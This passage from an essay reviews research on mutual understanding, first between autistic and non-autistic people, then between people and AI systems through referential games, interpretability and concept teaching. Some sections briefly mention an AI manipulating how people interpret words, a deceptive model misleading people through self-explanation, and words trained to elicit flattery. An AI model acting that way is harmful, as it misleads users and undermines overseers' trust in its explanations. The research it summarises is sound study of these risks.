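The 2025 study was much larger, with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They passed on a fictional story and a factual text in chains of six. This time the mixed chains did as well as the matched ones. The story results were about eight times as likely if the kind of chain made no difference as if it did, and the factual text results were 125 times as likely.

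The deficit account did little better, because autistic chains didn't differ overall from non-autistic ones. The autistic chains lost details from the fictional story slightly faster, but nobody had predicted this effect, and it didn't appear with the factual text.

Crompton and colleagues think the earlier effect may have disappeared because the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and other respects. Some autistic participants may also have been masking, or working hard to behave as non-autistic people expect. Retelling a story is also less interactive than ordinary conversation, so it might not reveal the difficulties people have there.

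*Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* seems to weaken this last explanation. ("Neurotype" here means whether someone is autistic.) In the study, 62 adults worked in pairs to put abstract figures in the right order over several rounds, once with an autistic partner and once with a non-autistic partner. All three kinds of pair became more efficient with practice, and matched pairs were no more efficient than mixed ones.

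### Building signals without words

Everyone in these studies could rely on a shared language. *Communicative misalignment in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Wadge, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) removed language by using the game in which one player moves a shape on a board to show the other where to go. The study tested seven autistic pairs, eight mixed pairs and eleven non-autistic pairs. Each pair played 80 rounds, and the partners took turns signalling.

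Non-autistic pairs solved the most problems, mixed pairs came next, and autistic pairs solved the fewest. The deficit account predicts this order. But the samples were small, and the differences between mixed pairs and the other two groups only just reached statistical significance.

The autistic players planned and moved much like the non-autistic players. They also used about as many different signals, roughly five each, and changed them as readily after a misunderstanding. But autistic pairs showed less of what Wadge and colleagues call alignment, where partners use the same kind of signal in neighbouring rounds, than either of the other groups. For example, if one player showed a direction by stepping in and out of a square, the partner might use a different signal when his turn came.

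As a baseline, Wadge and colleagues also compared the signals of players who had never met. These strangers often chose the same signal when a problem had an obvious solution, but not when several solutions were possible. Non-autistic partners still chose matching signals on these ambiguous problems, apparently because they drew on what they had already worked out together. Autistic and mixed pairs behaved more like the strangers.

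Two people can understand each other without using the same signals, as the Danish and Portuguese women did when each spoke her own language. So low alignment does not prove misunderstanding. But pairs that aligned more often also solved more problems (correlation 0.76).

A later experiment suggests that autistic people find it harder to update their adjustments to a partner than to make them in the first place. In *Partner-dependent communication without dynamic adaptation in autism* (Koch, van Langen and colleagues, 2026), 139 autistic and non-autistic adults guided a partner to a hidden acorn by moving a bird on a screen. The researchers told them that the partner was sometimes an adult and sometimes a five-year-old, but the same experimenter played both, without knowing which he was supposed to be. At first, both groups kept the bird on the acorn's square slightly longer for the "child".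 Non-autistic participants gradually stopped doing this as the "child" proved just as capable as the adult, but autistic participants showed no reliable change.

The autistic participants did respond as much as the others when a red cross showed that a round had failed. They also succeeded in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with 64 and 65 per cent in two non-autistic groups. The extra time for the child averaged less than a tenth of a second, so they lost little by keeping it up. The results suggest that autistic people may revise their view of a partner less readily when the evidence is only implicit. They don't show whether an autistic partner would have made this easier, because one person played every partner.

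### Getting along and reading each other accurately

Besides measuring how well people pass on information, researchers ask about rapport, or how well people feel they get along. *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions* defines rapport as both harmonious connection and mutual understanding, but people can have one without the other. The parents who agreed that their son should be home "early" got along well but didn't understand each other.

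In the 2020 study, participants in non-autistic chains reported more rapport than those in mixed chains. Participants in autistic chains also reported more rapport with the person who told them the story, but not clearly more with the person they told it to. In the 2025 study, which used a 500-point scale, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners' ratings showed a similar pattern with smaller differences. Listeners in autistic chains gave almost the same ratings as those in mixed chains, although Crompton and colleagues conclude that people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype.

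Matching seems to matter more for rapport when people do something together. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues asked 143 adults to build towers in groups of four (*Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, 2025). Members of all-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendly than members of mixed groups did.

A third measure is how accurately people judge each other's thoughts and feelings. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, showed 81 adults from the general population videos of people describing emotional events. The viewers continuously rated how strongly the speaker felt, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the speaker's own. For happy events, the correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic speakers and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad events it was 0.91 and 0.86, and for anger and fear there was no significant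 difference. The study used only two speakers from each group, so the result may reflect those four people rather than autism.

Cheang and colleagues also expected viewers with more autistic traits to do better with the autistic speakers, but these viewers did not. Earlier studies they describe also found little evidence of an advantage for similar minds. In one, autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic observers at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces. In another, participants watched animations in which autistic or non-autistic people had used triangles to act out coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers understood the non-autistic animations better, but autistic viewers did equally well with both. Research on movement is more favourable to the mismatch account. Crompton and colleagues cite a finding that autistic observers predict autistic people's actions better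 than non-autistic people's.

The evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people is thus stronger than the evidence that autistic people read each other well. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) found in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* that both groups believe they are better at reading their own group. They could be wrong, as the participants in Marti and colleagues' study were when they assumed that others shared their meanings.

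### Whether the hypothesis is clear enough to test

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that researchers have defined the idea poorly, confused it with other concepts, and failed to show how their predictions follow from it. They advise against applying it in practice until this improves. For example, Milton's definition implies that communication gets harder as people's outlooks diverge. The prediction that autistic people communicate well with each other doesn't clearly follow from this, because two people with the same diagnosis may have very different outlooks.

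Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the deficit account is no clearer. In a review, Bollen found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. Some tests also treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as a sign of empathy, so autistic people may score badly simply because they express empathy differently. This is a serious objection to much of the evidence for a deficit, but it does not make the double empathy hypothesis more precise.

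Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that difficulties between autistic people need not count against the hypothesis, because autistic people grow up learning non-autistic norms and may go on masking in each other's company. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute good understanding between autistic people to similarity and poor understanding to masking. Researchers could test the argument by measuring masking, as Crompton and colleagues recommend. If it is right, autistic pairs who mask least should understand each other best.

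Bollen and van Grunsven give more weight to autistic people's own accounts, which often describe easy conversations with other autistic people. Such accounts are good evidence of what these conversations are like, but weaker evidence of how much each person understood. Bollen and van Grunsven add that the deficit account has encouraged people to treat autistic people as less than fully human. That is a good reason for researchers to be careful about what they call a deficit, but it doesn't show which pairs understand each other best.

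According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton answers that the idea comes from sociological theory rather than psychological science, and that it does need refining. As a description of how two people misread each other, it does not depend on autistic pairs understanding each other well. The man and his colleague misunderstood each other whether or not she would have got on better with someone else.

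### Which similarities help

People can pass on a story without processing social information in the same way, at least if they speak the same language. Processing it in the same way isn't enough for understanding either, since the autistic pairs had the most trouble in the wordless game. A shared language may have helped the mixed chains because both groups already knew what the words meant. In the wordless game, players had to work out new meanings from each other's moves, so differences in how they adjusted could matter more.

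A diagnosis is also a crude measure of similarity. Two autistic people may differ in age, humour and interests, and one of them may have more in common with a non-autistic friend. *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, published in The Conversation, criticises research on double empathy for neglecting other differences, such as gender. Participants in the 2025 chains also all spoke and had high average IQs, so the results may not apply to autistic people who do not speak or who have an intellectual disability.

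Specific similarities, such as habits of conversation, may matter more than a shared diagnosis. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs feel more rapport when they look at each other and say things like "uh huh", while autistic pairs feel more rapport when they do less of this. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* (2026) reports that mixed pairs leave longer gaps between turns. Someone who expects an "uh huh" and doesn't hear one may repeat an explanation that the listener already understood.

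People can often deal with such a difference without becoming more alike. The autistic colleague could tell the man that she goes quiet when she is following closely, and he could ask her what she liked about his talk as well as what confused her.

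## Whether people and AI systems reinterpret each other

The man and his autistic colleague can each explain how they talk and adjust to what they hear. A conversational AI system can apparently do the same. A person can ask it what it means by a word, object to the answer, and get a different one. Habibi and colleagues studied conversations of this kind and concluded that shared understanding comes from people and AI systems exchanging and reinterpreting symbols, rather than from agreement alone. If so, these systems can reinterpret symbols during a conversation, which the picking machine could not do without an engineer.

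### What makes an activity good

Habibi and colleagues start from symbolic interactionism, a theory of society that the sociologist Herbert Blumer set out in three premises:

1. People act towards things according to what those things mean to them.
2. These meanings come from people's dealings with one another and are not built into the things.
3. People handle and change the meanings through a process of interpretation.

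A widow may refuse to sell her wedding ring, though it is only a small piece of metal. It matters to her because of how people around her treat such rings, and it may come to mean something else if she remarries. Habibi and colleagues think that AI systems usually leave out this change in meaning because their definitions are static.

In the first study, 20 people aged 18 to 24 talked with a scripted agent about a good activity to suggest for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The agent proposed that a good activity is a thrilling one, and fifteen people agreed. The agent then said that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a famous bakery was offering a sourdough class the next morning, though this was "not a thrilling activity". Twelve of the fifteen chose the class.

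In a second task, the agent suggested that memorable parties are crowded, and all 20 participants disagreed. It then told them that the relative they were planning for preferred small gatherings with close friends, and 16 used this in their plans.

In the second study, researchers instructed a large language model to ask each of 16 participants what "good" or "memorable" meant to them. The model was then to bring up a conflict between the participant and someone close to them, propose a meaning that reconciled the two sides, and suggest an activity based on that meaning. Eleven participants completed the survey afterwards. Seven felt the model had followed what they meant, and four felt it had not. Some participants found it pushy, and one described it as "forcing".

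### Whether anyone's meaning changed

In the first study, only the participants could have reinterpreted anything, because the researchers had written the agent's lines in advance.

Participants also probably did not change what they meant by "good". Suppose a participant thinks that a good activity for a friend is one the friend will enjoy. She knows nothing about the friend, so she accepts "thrilling" as a reasonable guess. When she hears that the friend likes baking, she picks the class. She has learned something about her friend, but "good" means the same to her as before. Habibi and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that participants shifted the meaning "(or maybe their interpretation)". The researchers could have tested this by asking participants to choose for a second friend. Someone who had only learned that the first friend likes baking would have no reason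 to give up "thrilling" for the second.

The party task has a similar problem. Nine participants had already said that a memorable party has few guests or close guests, so the news about their relative only confirmed what they thought.

The second study is better evidence because the model could respond to what people said. One participant first described a memorable party as a celebration of a personal achievement. After the model mentioned a party for a best friend's marriage, the participant began to count a welcoming atmosphere as part of what makes a party memorable, which looks like a change in how they apply the word "memorable". The model often used people's remarks in its later suggestions, but more than a third of those surveyed thought it had lost track of what they meant.

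Neither study compared people who reinterpreted a word with people who simply agreed on one. The claim that agreement is not enough is therefore based more on Blumer's theory than on the results. The studies suggest that an AI system can get people to reconsider how they apply a word, and Habibi and colleagues warn that someone could use this to manipulate people.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

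People can also learn concepts from a machine that doesn't talk. AlphaZero is a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack.

They represented each concept as a direction in the space of the program's internal activity, and searched for directions connected with its plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples. Then they picked chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles:

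1. Each grandmaster chose a move in positions illustrating three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster then saw AlphaZero's move in the same positions, together with the continuations it had calculated.
3. Finally, the grandmaster chose a move in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move. The number of puzzles follows from the totals that Schut and colleagues report.

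| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, though one found only one more move. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so easier puzzles may explain part of the gain. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

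The grandmasters' comments also suggest that they were doing more than memorising moves. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square that AlphaZero reached in two moves. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack another square, and Black pushed a pawn in reply. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's way "clever", because the advanced pawn would later help White to attack.

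AlphaZero supplied moves without explaining them, and the grandmasters worked out what the moves were for, much as Kuhn's physics students learn what "force" means from examples. This is good evidence that people can acquire concepts from a very different cognitive architecture. But only the grandmasters learned anything. AlphaZero had no representation of what they found confusing, and it would have played the same moves whether or not they understood.

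### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can point to positions on a board, but many of a language model's concepts have no such examples. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing words for them, much as people coined "doomscroll." It argues that a human word will often only partly overlap with a machine's concept, while a long description is too cumbersome to use each time.

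In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of a concept such as flattering answers or incorrect ones. People could then use the word to get the model to produce flattery, incorrect answers or text of a certain length.

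The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant, and it defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They checked such explanations by giving them to the model and measuring whether its answers changed as intended, which is a better test than asking whether the explanations sound right.

Some of the explanations contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have similar effects on the model. Someone who read these words in their ordinary sense would misunderstand the model, even though both were using English.

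A new word of this kind is closer to a fixed mapping than to reinterpretation. The researchers choose the concept and the examples, and the rest of the model does not change. In Davidson's terms, the model has probably learned a new word for something it could already represent. The person may learn more if the model's explanation describes a concept that no human word quite captures.

### Explanation as a conversation

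Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, have also begun to ask what the person receiving an explanation needs. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, argues that an explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person, and well communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. Ayonrinde suggests using the model's representations to teach people the concepts they lack, either before the explanation or through a dialogue.

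Kim, Hewitt and colleagues go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) and propose that the model itself should do the teaching. It would track what a person knows and where she is confused, and use this to help her understand it better. For example, a talking version of AlphaZero might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and design puzzles to suit. Unlike the real AlphaZero, it would change its explanations in response to her mistakes.

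Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead people, which makes the method a poor choice when safety depends on the answer. They also acknowledge that the method is hard to evaluate, because each person's replies shape the explanation that person gets. They suggest that researchers could alter parts of the model while it explains itself, and look for contradictions between its explanation and their changes.

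These proposals are part of a wider interest in how people and AI systems adapt to each other. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 400 papers and finds significant gaps in research on mutual understanding and on long-term interaction.

### A partner who was a program

One experiment seems to fill part of this gap. Li and Song's *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that a method in which "humans and AI mutually adapt" succeeded in 85.5 per cent of attempts at a navigation task, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted.

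The task took place on a grid of 64 squares with obstacles. The AI had to reach a goal but could see only the nine squares around it. Its partner could see the whole map and send short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. Both could change how they used the messages.

But the partner was another program, which Li and Song built to act as they thought a person might. When it received a message from the AI, it had a 10 per cent chance of updating its table of signals, and it garbled 5 per cent of its own words. They say in their limitations that they used "human surrogates rather than actual participants". The experiment therefore shows how two programs, like the urn learners, adapt to each other, but it is not direct evidence about people.

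The result is hard to interpret even as a finding about programs. The version in which only the AI adapted also lacked other parts of the method, including an instructor that gave guidance, so mutual adaptation may not explain the whole difference. When Li and Song tested 15 variants of their method separately, none succeeded in more than 19 per cent of attempts.

### Describing the same baskets again

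Experiments with real people have mostly used the picture-matching game in which human partners arrive at names like "the ice skater". In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a director described 12 baskets for a matcher to put in order. The partners typed freely to each other and repeated the task over four rounds. In some pairs, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, played one or both roles, with access to everything the partners had written.

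| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | AI | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| AI | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| AI | AI | 18 | −5.3 |

Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80 per cent to over 90 per cent while they used fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. AI directors began at least as accurately as human ones, but then added new details to descriptions that had already worked, or went through the baskets in the wrong order. When people asked them for clarification, the replies sometimes helped so little that the people gave up. AI matchers tended to repeat a whole description back where a person would have typed "got it". They sometimes then placed the wrong basket, even though repeating a description is usually good evidence of understanding.

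Some of these failures have little to do with understanding a partner. Someone who loses her place in a list may still understand the listener perfectly well. The researchers had also switched off the model's reasoning, the text it can write for itself before answering, so it would reply quickly. When they turned reasoning on for pairs of models, last-round accuracy was 92 or 100 per cent, compared with 77 per cent without it. Zeng and colleagues see no steady improvement in these runs, but pairs that start above 90 per cent have little room to improve. The follow-up had at most two runs per setting and no human partners, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with a reasoning model.

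*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for mixed pairs of one person and one AI. Partners could not discuss a description, but they found out after each choice whether it was right. Mixed pairs chose correctly only 54 per cent of the time at first, then improved about as steadily as human pairs did, without catching up. Human pairs cut their messages from 20 words to 6, while pairs of AIs went only from 58 to 56. People often say what a figure looks like, but only 5 per cent of messages between AIs relied on such comparisons alone, and many gave only geometric details.

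Pairs of AIs often reuse the same words, but they can do this without having agreed on names. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and recordings of 42 human pairs. It created artificial pairs by matching speakers from two different pairs who were describing the same figure at a similar stage. Among people, the artificial pairs had less overlap in their words than real partners did, because each real pair had developed its own names. Among the models, the overlap was about the same in artificial and real pairs. They used the same words because they were the same model doing the same task, and their shared history made no detectable difference.

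The models still identified the right figure in 95 per cent of rounds. They used about 129 words a round, compared with about 21 for people. Like a fixed mapping, a long description that any partner could follow does not depend on a shared past, but reading it takes effort every time.

Models may be able to shorten their descriptions even if they don't do so unprompted. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that they do when told forcefully to use few words, but not when asked to be concise and informative. A speaker also has to know which words this listener no longer needs. Zeng and colleagues note that mixed pairs in the experiment on conventions did poorly even when the researchers asked the model for shorter, more humanlike descriptions.

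Models seem better at following a partner's changes in wording than at making their own. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier work by Hua and Artzi in which models could often interpret names that got shorter from round to round, but were worse at producing them. So a model can reinterpret a word within a conversation rather than relying on a static definition, but it often fails to account for how its partner will interpret what it says. *Private Etymology* (2026) considers how a person and an AI system might keep and revise their own shared symbols over a much longer period.

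### When a question makes people less careful

An obvious remedy is for AI systems to ask more questions. A study cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that language models do much less than people to establish that they have understood, and tend to proceed as if common ground already existed. But *Is That Clear?* also points out that someone who has just answered a sensible question may feel understood and check the reply less carefully, even if it contains mistakes.

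Suppose a man asks an AI system to plan a meal for his sister. It asks whether she has any allergies, and he says she can't eat nuts. If the recipe then calls for marzipan, which contains almonds, he may not notice because the question reassured him. Although the system had good evidence of what he meant, he had no evidence yet that it would act on his answer. He would learn more if it listed the ingredients it had ruled out.

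### Why shared files are not enough

People who work with AI systems for months need their understanding to carry over from one conversation to the next, so they often keep goals, plans and records in files that both people and AI agents can read. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* how this worked in three teams, including their own at Microsoft Research.

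The first was a scientific team whose AI agent asked them questions one at a time before starting an analysis. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question, not having realised they disagreed. The team then discussed such questions until they agreed. But much of the discussion was never recorded in the files, so the agent and anyone absent could read the decision but not the reasons for it.

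In the second team, which did machine learning research, people believed they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted it slightly differently. They often discovered this only at their next meeting. AI agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues' own team put nearly everything into shared files, including transcripts of 186 meetings. Its agents looked first at the written goals, but these stayed the same while the team's intentions kept changing in conversation. An agent could therefore follow a goal exactly and still do something the team no longer wanted.

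Lindley and colleagues conclude that a team has to rebuild its understanding repeatedly. They recommend doing so especially before an action that would be hard to undo, by asking whether a goal is still current and what has changed since someone wrote it down. The three cases are small, one of them is the researchers' own, and nobody has yet tested the recommendations. Still, a file that records an agreement can go out of date unnoticed, like any fixed mapping, so people and agents have to work out what its words require now.

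### Whether a model means anything

Lindley and colleagues say that an agent "understands" only in the sense that it maintains representations and acts on them. Some philosophers would object that a language model has no contents for a person to understand. If they are right, mutual understanding is impossible, and a person can at most use the model's words to predict something, as the man did with "Zeus is in bad mood".

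The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a system can process symbols correctly without understanding them. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages in Chinese. He produces suitable replies by following a book of instructions, so people outside wrongly think he understands the language.

One answer is that content depends partly on things outside the system. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a picture "class 949". The label doesn't suggest strawberries, but people trained the program on pictures of strawberries, which is a reason to say that the label is about them. Similarly, some philosophers argue that a language model can refer to Napoleon because it learned the name from texts by people whose use of it traces back to him. Most human speakers are connected to Napoleon in the same indirect way.

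In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that theories on which content depends on outside facts, such as a word's history, can apply to AI systems once philosophers remove the features that fit only humans. On their approach, a system's outputs could be about something even if its internal workings were nothing like a human mind.

According to Chen and colleagues, critics reply that a system needs its own senses and actions to connect words with the world, or that it must intend to communicate something. The first requirement is too strong if it applies to every word, since people blind from birth understand a good deal about colour through language. But they have other senses, while a model trained only on text has none. The second requirement is harder to dispute. In Davidson's account, Mrs Malaprop means *epithet* because she intends her hearer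 to understand her that way. A model without intentions cannot mean anything by a word in this sense, although the word might still refer to something.

Researchers can look inside models for evidence of how they represent a subject, but the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, from which researchers could recover the state of the board. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. A model may therefore perform well whether its representation of the subject is accurate or badly distorted.

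Chen and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, people may agree on the facts about a system and disagree only about what counts as understanding. To apply the test for verbal disputes, they should drop the word "understand" and ask whether the system has an accurate representation, handles new cases, or has the right connection to the world.

A model could also meet all these conditions for understanding a subject without meeting them for understanding the person it is talking to. Suppose the gardener asks a language model whether her soft green tomato is ripe. The model learned the word "ripe" from texts by people who grew and ate tomatoes, so there is more reason to think it means "ready to eat" than to think the picking machine does. It may correctly answer that some varieties stay green when ripe. But if she has used "ripe" to mean "red" throughout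 the conversation, the model has understood tomatoes better than it has understood her. To understand each other, each would need to notice that the other uses the word differently.
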